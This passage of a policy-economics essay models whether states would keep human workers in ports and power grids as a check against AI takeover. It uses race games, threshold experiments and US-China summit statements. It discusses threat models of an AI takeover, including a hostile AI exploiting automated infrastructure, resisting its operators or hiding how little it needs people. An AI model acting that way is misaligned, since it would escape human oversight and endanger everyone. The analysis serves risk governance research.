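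A prisoners' dilemma arises easily if governments care more about their rivals than about losing control of AI. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that domination by a more capable opponent is an immediate risk, while AI systems drifting from human aims are a future one. In its formula, each economy's security equals its own AI capability minus ψ times its opponent's, where ψ is a rivalry coefficient. An economy that pauses alone becomes less secure, so both race.

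That formula leaves out the loss from a takeover, which amounts to setting L at zero, so both tests fail automatically. The formula also doesn't always produce a dilemma. If ψ is less than 1, each side values its own progress more than it minds the other's, so by their own measure both are better off when both race, and the game is a deadlock. Their own preferences create a dilemma only if ψ is above 1 or if they also care about the danger that the formula omits.

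*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes an experimental game in which each round is a deadlock. Two players who both develop AI unsafely get 2 each, while two who develop it safely get only 1 each. If only one player is unsafe, that player gets 2.4 and the other gets 0.6. But unsafe play also builds up a risk of losing everything. Once the maximum risk passes about 13 percent, two players who are always safe can expect more over the whole race than two who never are. Unsafe play still earns each player more in any single round, so the game as a whole becomes a prisoners' dilemma.

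Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, begin with the payoffs that they think supporters of racing have in mind: 3 each if neither side races, 2 each if both do, 4 for a side that races alone and 0 for the side it leaves behind. This is a prisoners' dilemma. They then argue that a race would make war, misuse and loss of control more likely, and they lower the payoff for racing together from 2 to 1. The game is still a prisoners' dilemma, because a side whose rival races still gets more by racing (1) than by holding back (0).

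Supporters of racing expect the winner to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate every other state. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt this. They argue that such an advantage might require being many steps ahead, and that a rival could close the gap by stealing the leading model or stop the leader by attacking its data centres. They therefore reduce the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 3, the same as for mutual restraint. This changes the game's label, because racing is no longer the dominant choice. They intend the numbers to show only how the outcomes rank. Even so, a tie is a fragile basis for a treaty, since even a small gain could tempt an indifferent state to cheat.

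They count the danger of racing only when both sides race, but a lone racer can also lose control of its AI, so its payoff should fall too. In a footnote, they also set aside the possibility that extinction may be much worse than domination by an adversary. Including it could have pushed the payoff for racing together below 0, in which case a state would rather be left behind than join in. The game would then be chicken if the lone racer's payoff stayed at 4, but if that payoff fell well below 3, restraint would be best whatever the other state did.

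Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND, get two of the labels out of one inequality. The first country to build AGI receives A and the other receives B. If one country speeds up and the other doesn't, the cautious one still gets there first with probability x, which is below one half. If anyone speeds up, both countries bear a cost c. The game is a prisoners' dilemma when

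(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c,

and a coordination game, equivalent to the assurance game here, when c is the larger side. For example, if coming first is worth 10 more than coming second and x is 0.3, speeding up alone is worth an extra 2, so a shared cost above 2 makes mutual caution stable. Since a single accelerating country already brings the full cost, p₁ equals p₂ and chicken can't arise. That assumption is reasonable for a machine that one laboratory might build. It is less obviously right for ports and power stations, where a second automated country could give a hostile AI another base.

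Others argue for the assurance game from the hawks' own premises. Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first. They conclude that a race would raise the risks of great-power war, loss of control and damage to liberal democracy, which makes it a "trust dilemma", their name for the assurance game. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) find that this holds only under some conditions. In one of their cases, the winner takes everything, racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, and there is little technological uncertainty. For two equally capable states, their formulas give an assurance game if a catastrophe is between about 1.6 and 8.9 times as bad as a safe victory is good. Below that range both race, and above it both pause whatever the other does.

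A commentary in Fortune (2026) also arrives at a stag hunt, but by stressing what the United States and China would gain from trade and from avoiding mistakes, such as an escalation that begins when one side overestimates the other's threat. These are good reasons to cooperate in general, but they don't show that a state would lose by quietly breaking one particular limit while trade continued, which is what the lead test requires. By contrast, Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts from a prisoners' dilemma in which cooperation would bring the most economic growth but the dominant equilibrium is for the United States and China to sabotage each other.

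### Whether states must only believe they can win

*Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025) defends the prisoners' dilemma against most of these objections. It argues that overfishing and climate change also start out as prisoners' dilemmas but become stag hunts as the damage builds up. No country benefits from an empty sea, all of them can see fish stocks falling, and they negotiate repeatedly over what to do. AGI lacks these features. Using a capability lead doesn't deplete it, rivals can't easily see each other's safety failures, and the first to succeed may end the game. The essay grants that the prize may be an illusion, because a state that rushes could lose control of what it builds. But governments act on what they believe, so they remain in the dilemma as long as both think they can race and win.

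I think this logic is correct. Every number in a payoff table stands for a government's estimate, and evidence that hasn't reached the government doesn't affect its choice. In practice, then, the choice depends on how strongly governments believe in the prize. Infrastructure differs greatly from AGI in this respect, because nobody expects to gain world dominance by automating container cranes.

On the previous section's figures, a port complex the size of Los Angeles and Long Beach might gain up to about $410 million a year by breaking the limit, counting both wages and strikes. Suppose the gain for all of a large country's ports and grids is a hundred times as high, or $41 billion, and its government values avoiding a takeover at only $30 trillion, roughly one year of American output. The government would pass the lead test if automating alone added 0.14 percentage points to the yearly chance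 of a takeover. Since a takeover would be irreversible, $30 trillion is surely too low, and a higher figure would make the test easier to pass.

Some governments would still put the added risk at zero, and then no value of L would be enough. Others might expect automated ports and factories to help them win a war or build AI faster, so g would again include the AGI prize. But for most infrastructure the temptation is savings on wages, more trade and fewer strikes, and a government needn't be very afraid of AI to think these aren't worth the danger.

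Infrastructure also has some of the helpful features that AGI lacks. A port takes years to automate, so governments can respond to one another as they go. Driverless cranes are hard to hide, though it is harder to see how many of the remaining workers could still shut the port down. But automating a port does not cause gradual damage, as overfishing does by shrinking the catch every year. A port might run for twenty years without dockers before its automation contributed to a takeover, and until then it would seem to prove the sceptics right.

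### Governments that disagree about the risk

So far both states have shared the same estimates, as in the model by Abraham and colleagues. If they disagree, each faces a different game. For example, a worried government might put the risks at 0, 5 and 9 percent and a sceptical one at 0, 1 and 4. By their own estimates, the worried government is in an assurance game and the sceptical one is in a prisoners' dilemma. The sceptical government automates. If the worried government expects this, it automates too, because a payoff of −8 is better than −9. The sceptical government's estimates are therefore enough to lead both to automate, although both would have preferred mutual restraint.

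A still more worried government, with estimates of 0, 5 and 12 percent, would keep restraining automation. It would then get −9, while the sceptic, now a free rider, would be 2 units ahead by its own estimate. A government that greatly fears a takeover can therefore be in a weak bargaining position, because its rival knows it will hold back anyway.

A government often won't know which kind of rival it has. Suppose the worried government, with its one-third threshold, thinks there is an even chance that the other side is a sceptic who will certainly automate. It will restrain only if it believes a non-sceptic would restrain at least two-thirds of the time. If it puts the chance of a sceptic above two-thirds, it will automate even if it is certain that a non-sceptic would restrain. A non-sceptic on the other side has to do the same calculation, so two governments that both fear a takeover may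 still automate because neither knows that the other shares its fear.

Public statements do little to remove the doubt. In every version of the game, a state does better if its rival limits automation, whatever the state itself plans to do, so a government that means to cheat has as much reason to praise human control as one that means to comply. In chicken, a government that is privately worried may also want to sound fearless so that its rival gives way.

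This is a reason to be cautious about the recent evidence, though it is fairly striking. *‘Under human control’* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Xi Jinping spoke at a White House summit on 24 September 2026 of ensuring that AI development is "always under human control", while Donald Trump had posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". Taken at face value, the two leaders disagree about the danger, and an automation limit between their countries could fail in the way described above, with the United States as the sceptic.

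China's official language on AI has become more anxious. According to CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), state media reported in 2025 that Xi had stressed superiority in AI and called for risk monitoring. By July 2026, Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) judged that his tone had moved from "might go wrong" to "is going wrong". Later that month, in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026), he called for early warning and emergency response systems for AI's "inherent and secondary risks". *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by the AI safety organisation MIRI, collects similar remarks from other occasions, including a call to ensure that "risks beyond human control do not occur".

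What the Chinese leadership means by control is less clear. In DigiChina's expert forum *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies says the July speech contains Xi's first known mention of "loss of control" specific to AI. But she points out that "control" in Chinese policy can also refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology, and she isn't sure that the leaders share foreign safety researchers' worry about misaligned AI. She also thinks the speech expresses high hopes for AI in physical machines as a source of growth. In the same forum, Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group leaves open whether the change of tone is strategic or opportunistic.

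Xi could sincerely fear losing control of AI and still see no reason to keep dockers in ports. A government might try to control AI by testing models before their release, or by giving officials a way to switch them off, and still automate its cranes. China already has dozens of automated port terminals. In the game, such a government has a large L and a high estimate of the overall danger but believes that p₁ is hardly greater than p₀, so it fails the lead test. An automation limit depends on how much danger a government thinks automated infrastructure adds, and neither leader appears to have said anything about that.

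The American position is also less uniform than Trump's post suggests. *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership* (Stan, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told AI laboratories to own their risks and said the United States would propose an incident warning system with China. The summit led to an agreement on a channel for AI incidents but no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The governments also agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Bessent has since announced its launch, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Analysts interviewed for ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) saw a shared risk and continuing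 competition, which fits a prisoners' dilemma and an assurance game equally well.

A channel for reporting incidents could matter more than the speeches, because it would give both governments some of the same evidence. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm from losing control has been rising since 2023, and they cite the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries expressed concern about catastrophic risks from advanced AI. Governments give up almost nothing by signing a declaration, so a detailed account of an AI system that resisted its operators would be harder to dismiss, particularly if it came from the government the incident had embarrassed. However, an incident confined to computer networks would be weak evidence of whether an AI could keep a port or a power station going without people.

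The two governments wouldn't have to agree on how much risk a lone automator adds. With L = 100 and g = 3, a state passes the lead test if it thinks the added risk is at least three points. If one government estimated five points and the other fifteen, neither would want to cheat on a partner that kept the limit. If they estimated two and four, they would be much closer together, but the first would fail the test and the second would pass. Even if they agreed on the risk, they could face different games because their gains differ. If both put the added risk at five points, a large economy with g = 3 would pass, while a small state that depends on its transshipment hub and stands to gain 6 would fail.

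## How takeover risk depends on how many states automate

In the two-state game, the same fear of a takeover could produce a prisoners' dilemma, an assurance game or chicken, depending on how much risk the first country to automate adds and how much the second adds. Nobody has measured either amount. But different accounts of how a takeover would work imply different patterns in how risk changes as more states automate, and economists have worked out how several of these patterns affect cooperation.

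### Sum, weakest link and best shot

Economists traditionally assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of what everyone contributes. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two other rules. Under the weakest-link rule, everyone gets only as much protection as the smallest contribution provides. If a ring of dikes surrounds a low island, the sea comes in over the lowest one. Under the best-shot rule, everyone benefits from the largest contribution, as when several laboratories look for a vaccine and everyone uses the best vaccine found.

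Human chokepoints could follow any of these rules. The weakest-link rule fits if one fully automated country is enough for a takeover, since the world is then only as safe as its least protected country. The best-shot rule fits if the AI needs a worldwide supply chain, with ore from one country, chips from another and ships to move them. A single essential link run by people who refuse to cooperate would then protect everyone. The sum rule fits if each automated country adds about the same amount of danger, perhaps by giving a hostile AI more factories to work with.

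Even if one automated country is enough for a takeover, automating more countries may still raise the risk. The weakest-link rule holds exactly if the same AI system operates everywhere and would use any country open to it. If each country runs its own AI, and each AI has an independent 5 percent chance of taking over, two automated countries carry a risk of 9.75 percent, so the second adds almost as much risk as the first.

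The best-shot rule has a different complication because an AI can look for substitutes. As in Mohseni's bargaining model, suppliers lose their leverage if the AI can go to someone else. The AI needs every essential link in the supply chain, but for each link it needs only one supplying country that has automated it. The world is therefore protected if there is at least one essential link that all the supplying countries keep under human control. If thirty countries can supply copper but only two can make a particular machine for chip factories, those two could protect everyone by keeping people in charge of making the machine, while protection through copper would require all thirty to keep people in charge of supplying it. Nearly every country has a power grid and many have large ports, so the example limit on grids and ports probably resembles the copper case.

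The rule also affects how complete a treaty must be, because one gap is enough to defeat it under the weakest-link rule, while most gaps are harmless under the best-shot rule. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that international coordination on AI requires attention to the gaps that cross-border development and use create, but not identical regulation.

### How the rules change the two-state game

The earlier payoffs show how each rule affects the states' incentives. Each state loses 100 in a takeover, gains 3 by automating alone, and gains 5 by following a rival that has automated, before counting the added danger. If there is no risk when neither state automates, the sum rule divides the total risk equally between the two automators. The weakest-link rule assigns all of it to the first, and the best-shot rule assigns all of it to the second.

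| Risk if both automate | Sum | Weakest link | Best shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | Prisoners' dilemma | Assurance game | Prisoners' dilemma |
| 8% | Assurance game | Assurance game | Chicken |
| 12% | Restraint is always better | Assurance game | Chicken |

Under the weakest-link rule, greater fear of a takeover can make mutual restraint stable, but it can't make a state hold back once its rival has automated. Under the best-shot rule, a state can always automate safely while its rival keeps its crews. If fear grows enough, the game becomes chicken, and each state hopes the other will keep its crews.

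*An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) strongly confirmed the theoretical prediction that free riding is lowest under the weakest-link rule and highest under the best-shot rule. The weakest-link result is encouraging for an automation limit, because a state that cheats also destroys its own protection.

However, states might still automate because they don't trust each other, and trust becomes harder as the group grows. With an 8 percent risk, a state in the two-state weakest-link game holds back if it thinks its rival is at least 50 percent likely to do the same. Suppose ten states faced the same payoffs, and automation by any one of the other nine did as much damage as automation by all of them. A state would then hold back only if it thought there was at least a 50 percent chance that all nine would. If the nine decide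 independently and are equally likely to hold back, each would have to be about 93 percent likely to do so.

### A known threshold

The whole danger could arrive when the first country automates (weakest link) or only when the last one does (best shot). An AI might instead need a threshold number of automated countries between these extremes, enough to give it the mines, factories and power stations it can't do without.

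Suppose ten identical states each gain 3 by automating, and all ten lose 20 if at least four automate. The gain stays at 3 whatever the others do, so the example leaves out rivalry. It has two kinds of equilibrium:

- Exactly three states automate. They get 3 each and the other seven get 0. If one of the seven joined them, it would gain 3 but lose 20. If one of the three stopped, it would give up 3 for nothing.
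- All ten automate, and each gets −17. A state that went back to human crews would get −20, because the other nine would still be over the threshold.

No other number of automated states is stable. If fewer than three states have automated, another can do so safely. If exactly four have, any of them could prevent the loss by stopping. If five to nine have, the loss will happen anyway, so each remaining state is better off automating and gaining the 3.

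The ten states as a group also do best when three automate, because they gain 9 units in total and there is no takeover. But every state would like to be one of the three, and there are 120 ways to choose them. The states could agree to share the 9 units equally, giving each 0.9, but nothing in the game would make the three automators keep sharing. A treaty could at least settle which three automate. After that, none of the other seven would want to break the limit as long as the rest complied.

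### An unknown threshold

Now suppose nobody knows the threshold, and it is equally likely to be any number from one to ten. If *k* states automate, the chance of a takeover is *k*/10, so each state's expected loss is 2*k*. A state that automates gains 3 but adds only 2 to its own expected loss, so it does better by automating, whatever the others do. Not knowing the threshold has therefore turned the game into a prisoners' dilemma. All ten states automate, a takeover is certain, and each state gets −17, when each would have got 0 if none had automated.

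Not knowing the threshold also makes restraint more valuable to the group. If the ten states know the threshold is four, they do best as a group by letting three of them automate. If they don't know it, even the first state to automate gains only 3 while imposing an expected loss of 2 on each of the ten, or 20 in total. The group would then do best if no state automated, but all ten automate when each decides for itself.

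States could cooperate without knowing the threshold exactly. If the threshold is equally likely to be any of *m* consecutive numbers, each automator within that range adds 20/*m* to its own expected loss. This exceeds the gain of 3 only when *m* is six or less. So if the states knew that the threshold was somewhere from three to eight, they could stop at two automators.

Restraint is better for a state when the number of possible thresholds is less than the loss from a takeover divided by the gain from automating, here 20/3 or about 6.7. If the loss were more than 30, restraint would be better even with all ten numbers possible. But if the fear of being left behind raised the gain to 5, the states would have to narrow the threshold to three possible numbers.

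### Barrett's model of treaties and catastrophe

The ten-state example is similar to, but simpler than, the climate change model in Barrett's *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (2013). In that model, each country chooses how much to cut its emissions. Each unit cut benefits every country slightly, and each further unit costs the country making it more than the last. If total cuts fall short of a threshold, every country also suffers a catastrophic loss. When countries know the threshold and the loss is large compared with the cost of avoiding it, there is both a safe equilibrium and a dangerous one. A treaty then only has to coordinate countries on the safe equilibrium, and every country joins.

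Barrett uses an experiment by other researchers to explain why nobody leaves such a treaty. Six players have €40 each and must contribute €120 between them, or each faces a 90 percent chance of losing whatever is left. A treaty sets each player's contribution at €20. If one player leaves, the other five contribute only €84 in total. The player who left can then pay the missing €36 and keep €4, or pay nothing and keep €4 on average. Either way, that player ends up with much less than the €20 they would have kept by staying. The five who remain keep €23.20 each if the missing money arrives, so leaving benefits them at the leaver's expense, which is the opposite of free riding. But the argument assumes that the five can commit themselves before the sixth player decides.

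An unknown threshold removes most of this discipline. In an example with twenty countries and a known threshold of 600 units, the countries can sustain the safe outcome if the catastrophe would cost each of them at least 421. Suppose instead that the threshold could be anywhere from 500 to 700. To be completely safe, each country has to cut 35 units. The last unit costs it about 35, brings it an ordinary benefit of 1 and reduces the chance of catastrophe by 1/200, so a country will make that cut only if the catastrophe would cost it at least 6,800. (Barrett's table puts this figure at 11,560, which doesn't seem to follow from the model's own formula for a country's best choice.)

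Uncertainty about the size of the catastrophe matters much less than uncertainty about the threshold, because countries that care only about average outcomes can plan for the average loss. If the same holds for automation, governments could disagree about how bad a takeover would be and still keep a limit, as long as they all thought it bad enough. They would have more trouble if they didn't know how many countries would have to automate to trigger one. In his slides on *The Paris Agreement*, Barrett describes the international system as very bad at enforcement and very good at coordination, and coordination would be enough if the threshold were known.

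### Experiments with known and unknown thresholds

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested the theory on 400 students in Magdeburg, who played in groups of ten. Each player had €11 to spend and another €20 set aside so that nobody would go home in debt. A player could buy up to ten poker chips at 10 cents each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip bought paid each member of the group 5 cents, but if the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. Each player went home with €32.50 if everyone bought 15 chips, and with €16 if nobody bought any. Before buying, each player proposed a target for the group and pledged to buy a number of chips, but neither was binding.

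Eight of the ten groups that knew both the threshold and the loss reached the threshold. In each of the other two, a single player bought far fewer chips than promised. When the threshold was known but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten groups succeeded. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, nine of the ten groups bought too few to have any chance of reaching it, and the tenth had a 7 percent chance but lost. When both were unknown, three groups had some chance, at most 20 percent, and all three lost.

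Not knowing the threshold also made promises less reliable. Players who knew it almost always bought at least as many chips as they had pledged, but 82 percent of those who didn't know it bought fewer. Groups that didn't know the threshold proposed higher targets than groups that did, but they bought an average of only 77 chips against an average proposal of 166. Ambitious pledges to limit automation may therefore be unreliable while the threshold is unknown.

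Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, then varied how precisely the players knew the threshold. Each expensive chip paid its buyer back 5 cents, leaving a net cost of 95 cents. Dividing the €15 loss by 95 cents gives a dividing line of 15.8 chips, calculated the same way as 20/3 in the ten-state example. The theory predicted success if the range of possible thresholds was narrower than 15.8 chips.

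With a range of 145 to 155, four of ten groups made themselves completely safe, and the other six had at least a 30 percent chance of avoiding the loss. Widening the range by five chips on each side, to 140 to 160, was enough to make cooperation collapse. No group avoided the loss at that range or at 135 to 165. The experiment covers 500 students, but its results for the known threshold and the widest range match the 2012 results so closely that they probably come from the same groups.

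A third paper by the pair, *Negotiating to Avoid “Gradual” versus “Dangerous” Climate Change* (2014), reports these results again and compares them with ten groups that faced no threshold. Those groups bought 49 chips on average, compared with 77 for groups facing an unknown threshold, so a danger that nobody can locate does make people more careful, but not careful enough. The theory predicts zero for both.

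In *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues (2011) put 300 students in groups of six, gave each student €40 and let them contribute over ten rounds. If a group's total contributions fell short of a threshold, its members lost 90 percent of their remaining money. All ten groups that knew the threshold was €120 reached it. Of the twenty groups that knew only the odds of different thresholds, four contributed at least €120, and of the twenty that didn't know even the odds, one did.

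Contributions in the groups facing the most uncertainty also depended strongly on how the game began. In one set of groups that didn't know the odds, the lowest-contributing group gave €26 in total after starting with €6 in the first round, and the highest gave €118 after starting with €14. Groups that shared the burden equally tended to contribute more. If states behave similarly, early restraint by a few large economies could lead to much more restraint overall, especially if those economies appear to bear comparable burdens.

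*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) used much the same game to test whether better information halfway through can keep a group from failing. The 240 participants, recruited at the University of Western Australia, again played in groups of six. Ninety percent of groups succeeded when they knew the threshold was $120. When it could be anywhere from $0 to $240, groups contributed enough to have a 42 percent chance of success on average. That is much better than in the games with poker chips, probably in part because the range started at zero, so every dollar contributed improved the odds.

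Some groups learned after five rounds that the threshold was between $84 and $156. This didn't help, and their average chance of staying safe was 38 percent. Others learned that it was between $108 and $132, and their average chance was 61 percent. With only ten groups of each kind, the improvement from 42 to 61 percent could be luck, although the groups with the more precise warning did contribute significantly more in the second half. Only two of these ten groups paid the $132 that would have guaranteed their safety, even though an equal share of it was $22 per player, just $2 more than an equal share of $120.

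### From students to states

*How Well do Economic Games Model Collective Climate Action?*, by Martin, Timmons and Lunn, reviews 165 sources and describes how such games simplify the trade-off between individual and collective interests. This simplification lets researchers change one thing at a time, such as what players know about the threshold. Players did worse when they didn't know the threshold, and this held in different games and on two continents, so that comparison deserves more trust than any particular success rate. The results don't show that eight in ten treaties with a known threshold would work.

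Governments have some advantages over the students. They deal with one another for decades, can inspect each other's ports and can respond to cheating. But scrutiny may not achieve much without penalties. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* describes another experiment by Barrett and Dannenberg, in which players reviewed each other's pledges, as governments do under the Paris Agreement. The reviews raised targets and pledges but barely raised contributions. "What they want is some kind of assurance that others will contribute," Barrett said.

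In other ways the students had an easier problem than governments do. They had equal amounts of money, faced the same losses and could rely on the experimenters to take the money if they missed the threshold. A government may doubt that automating its ports could ever lead to a takeover and suspect that others exaggerate the danger to hold it back. No one knows how likely each possible threshold for a takeover is, and the groups studied by Dannenberg and colleagues did worst when they lacked this information.

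### Whether anyone could locate the threshold

Nobody has worked out how many countries would have to be automated before an AI could take over. A count may be the wrong measure, because China's mines, factories and ports might be enough on their own and those of twenty small island states might not. The number would fall as AI and robots improved. Cotra and Lee disagree by decades about when AI could sustain itself without people, so they would presumably disagree about how much of the world it would need to control in any given year.

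Barrett cites research that used evidence from ancient climates to place the danger point for the polar ice sheets somewhere between 350 and 550 parts per million of carbon dioxide, but there are no past AI takeovers to learn from. Engineers could run a port or a power station for a month with nobody on site and record what broke. Repeating the test every year would show how quickly these sites were becoming able to run without people, but it would be weak evidence of whether an AI could keep a whole country going. A hostile AI might also hide how little it needed people.

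Barrett also warns that signs of a natural threshold tend to appear only when it is close, and by then stopping in time is expensive or impossible. The problem seems at least as serious for infrastructure, because a country that dismissed its dockers ten years ago can't quickly bring back crews who know how to run the port by hand.

How much this uncertainty matters depends on how large the danger is relative to the gain from automating. In the earlier estimate, a large country gained $41 billion a year by breaking the limit and stood to lose $30 trillion in a takeover, so it would keep the limit if automating raised the yearly risk of a takeover by at least 0.14 percentage points. Suppose there are ten such countries and the threshold is equally likely to be any number from one to ten. Each country then has a one-in-ten chance of being the one that crosses it, so it would keep the limit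 only if it thought crossing the threshold would raise the yearly risk by ten times as much, or about 1.4 points. A very worried government might think so. A government that put the increase at half a point would automate, though it would have kept the limit if it had known that its own automation would cross the threshold.

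## What models of the AI race find about mutual restraint

The analysis so far has assumed that each state decides only once whether to automate. Real governments can watch one another and speed up or slow down, and a state has less reason to fear falling behind if it can respond in time. Economists have studied these repeated decisions in the race to develop AI, and their models are the closest existing guide to an automation limit.

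### When two rivals slow down together

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government forcing them to. Each firm chooses a development speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing) and can change it at any moment. A firm that pauses keeps the capability it already has. Safety, meaning the level of capability people know how to handle, advances at a fixed speed v between 0 and 1. A disaster can strike only while the more advanced firm is above that level, and it would permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard, or the chance of disaster per unit of time, may grow as the leading firm gets further ahead of safety.

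If a firm has capability A₁ and its rival has A₂, the firm earns profit at the rate

exp(αA₁ − βA₂).

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, α is how much a firm's own progress adds to its profit, and β is how much its rival's progress subtracts from that profit. They assume that α is larger than β, so both firms earn more if they advance together.

They then compare racing with pacing, in which both firms advance only as fast as safety does. The comparison uses an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make a race as costly to the firms as the real one, in which the danger may grow. There are three regions:

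- If the effective hazard is below (1 − v)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and the firms can't keep pacing.
- If it is between (1 − v)(α − β) and (1 − v)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If it is above (1 − v)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, v is 1/2, α is 2 and β is 1. The cutoffs are then 0.5 and 1.0, so the example's effective hazard of 0.9 leaves both outcomes possible. The paper doesn't say how long a unit of time is, but the numbers are easier to picture if it is ten years. Racing then adds 20 percent a year to a firm's own profit and takes 10 percent a year from its rival's, and the firms discount future profits at 30 percent a year. The cutoffs become effective hazards of 5 and 10 percent a year, and the example's effective hazard becomes 9 percent a year.

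The lower cutoff is 5 percent because two firms that both race advance twice as fast as two that both pace, which adds 5 percentage points a year to the growth of each firm's profit. If the hazard is below 5 percent, the game is a deadlock rather than a prisoners' dilemma, because the extra growth outweighs the risk for both firms even though neither gets ahead.

The upper cutoff comes from the case where one firm is slightly ahead and its rival will race no matter what. If the leader slows to the safe speed, it removes the danger until its rival catches up, but it gives up 10 percentage points of annual profit growth. When the hazard is above 10 percent, the leader gains by slowing down alone for a while, so racing can't be an equilibrium.

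At 9 percent, the firms are in an assurance game. Pacing together is worth 4.0 years of initial profit to each firm, and racing together is worth 3.45. But a leader that paces while its rival races gets only 3.40, so it would rather race too. The model doesn't predict whether the firms will pace together or race together.

In the model, no parameter values produce a prisoners' dilemma, because each firm sees the other's speed immediately. A firm that speeds up can't get far ahead before its rival does the same, so it gains little from racing alone.

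The firms also have to pause in time. Pausing doesn't remove capabilities that are already unsafe, so the firms remain in danger while they wait for safety to catch up. If the hazard above the safety level is a constant 9 percent a year, the formulas imply that two tied firms will wait only if catching up takes no more than about 15 months, because otherwise they do better by racing on.

Fudenberg and Koh's firms count only their own lost profits, so they would accept a yearly risk of nearly 5 percent for a little more growth. Firms that cared about any of the harm to society would find pacing easier to sustain, and the same should hold for governments that care whether their citizens survive. Other assumptions in the model are optimistic: both firms know how dangerous each level of capability is, and safety improves at the same speed however little they spend on it. Cooperation in the model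 also doesn't guarantee safety, because if the firms are patient enough, they can sometimes both earn more by taking turns to race beyond the safety level than by pacing.

### When a rival's progress stays hidden

AI companies use models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed delay before a new capability becomes visible and starts to bring profit and danger. A firm that secretly speeds up builds a lead during the delay, and its rival races once it finds out but can't close the gap. Each firm therefore again has an incentive to speed up, as in a prisoners' dilemma.

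How long a delay the firms can tolerate depends on the hazard. Suppose that the hazard is constant above the safety level and that the other numbers stay as they were. Fudenberg and Koh's formula then implies these limits:

| Hazard above the safety level | Longest delay at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| 5% a year | None |
| 6% a year | 0.9 years |
| 7% a year | 2.0 years |
| 8% a year | 3.5 years |
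| 9% a year | 6.1 years |
| 10% a year or more | Any delay |

A small change in the danger thus greatly changes how good the monitoring has to be. Even if pacing can last, racing remains possible at every level of danger in this version. If two tied firms expect each other to race, neither can make itself safer by slowing down alone, because its rival would still create the danger.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for example by letting an outside evaluator such as METR work inside the company. But their analysis assumes that a hidden model brings no profit and no danger until it is released. In practice, a company can use an unreleased model to speed up its research and could lose control of the model, so a long delay before release may be worse than the table suggests.

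Faster detection can also have a perverse effect. In an earlier model, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm can't restart once it has stopped, and that the danger comes from developing the technology, not from using it. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point. If each learns too slowly, an equilibrium exists in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. If they learn faster, they do eventually stop, but each would like to stop second, after confirming that its rival has stopped. On average, they go too far by an amount at most roughly proportional to the average delay.

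The firms in this model may also suspect that their rival is irrational and will never stop. When trust is low, they race until disaster strikes. When trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. At intermediate levels of trust, they may either stop at once or race until disaster strikes. Somewhat faster detection can then make an early stop impossible, because each firm loses little by waiting for the other to stop first. An early stop becomes possible again only when detection is faster still. A modest improvement in inspections could therefore leave two wary governments waiting for each other to stop.

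Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, reach a simpler result for two states that already have an agreement. They propose AI chips with a built-in processor that can prove what the chip has been used for, and ask whether a state would still try to cheat. Let the agreement be worth 1 to each state. Let U be the value of winning an AI race, R the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and W the chance that the first state to cheat would win if there were no catastrophe. Neither state gains by cheating if

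U(1 − R)W < 1.

If winning is worth 1.5 and a race has a 10 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, a state should cheat only if it thinks it has at least a 74 percent chance of winning. Quick detection should keep the first cheater's chance of winning close to 50 percent, because its rival can soon respond. But if winning is worth 2, the threshold drops to 56 percent, and even a short head start might be enough to make cheating worthwhile.

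If R is high enough, even a state that is certain to win the race doesn't benefit from cheating. Aarne and Petrie give this cutoff as 1/U, where U is the value of winning, but their own condition implies 1 − 1/U. When U is 1.5, the correct cutoff is 33 percent, not 67 percent, so in this case they understate how stable the agreement is.

The models overstate the stability of mutual restraint because they treat defeat as no better than catastrophe. The papers acknowledge that a state would probably rather be conquered by people than destroyed by AI. If a safe defeat were worth 0.5 instead of 0, the threshold in the first example would drop from 74 to 61 percent.

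### What states expect from winning and from losing

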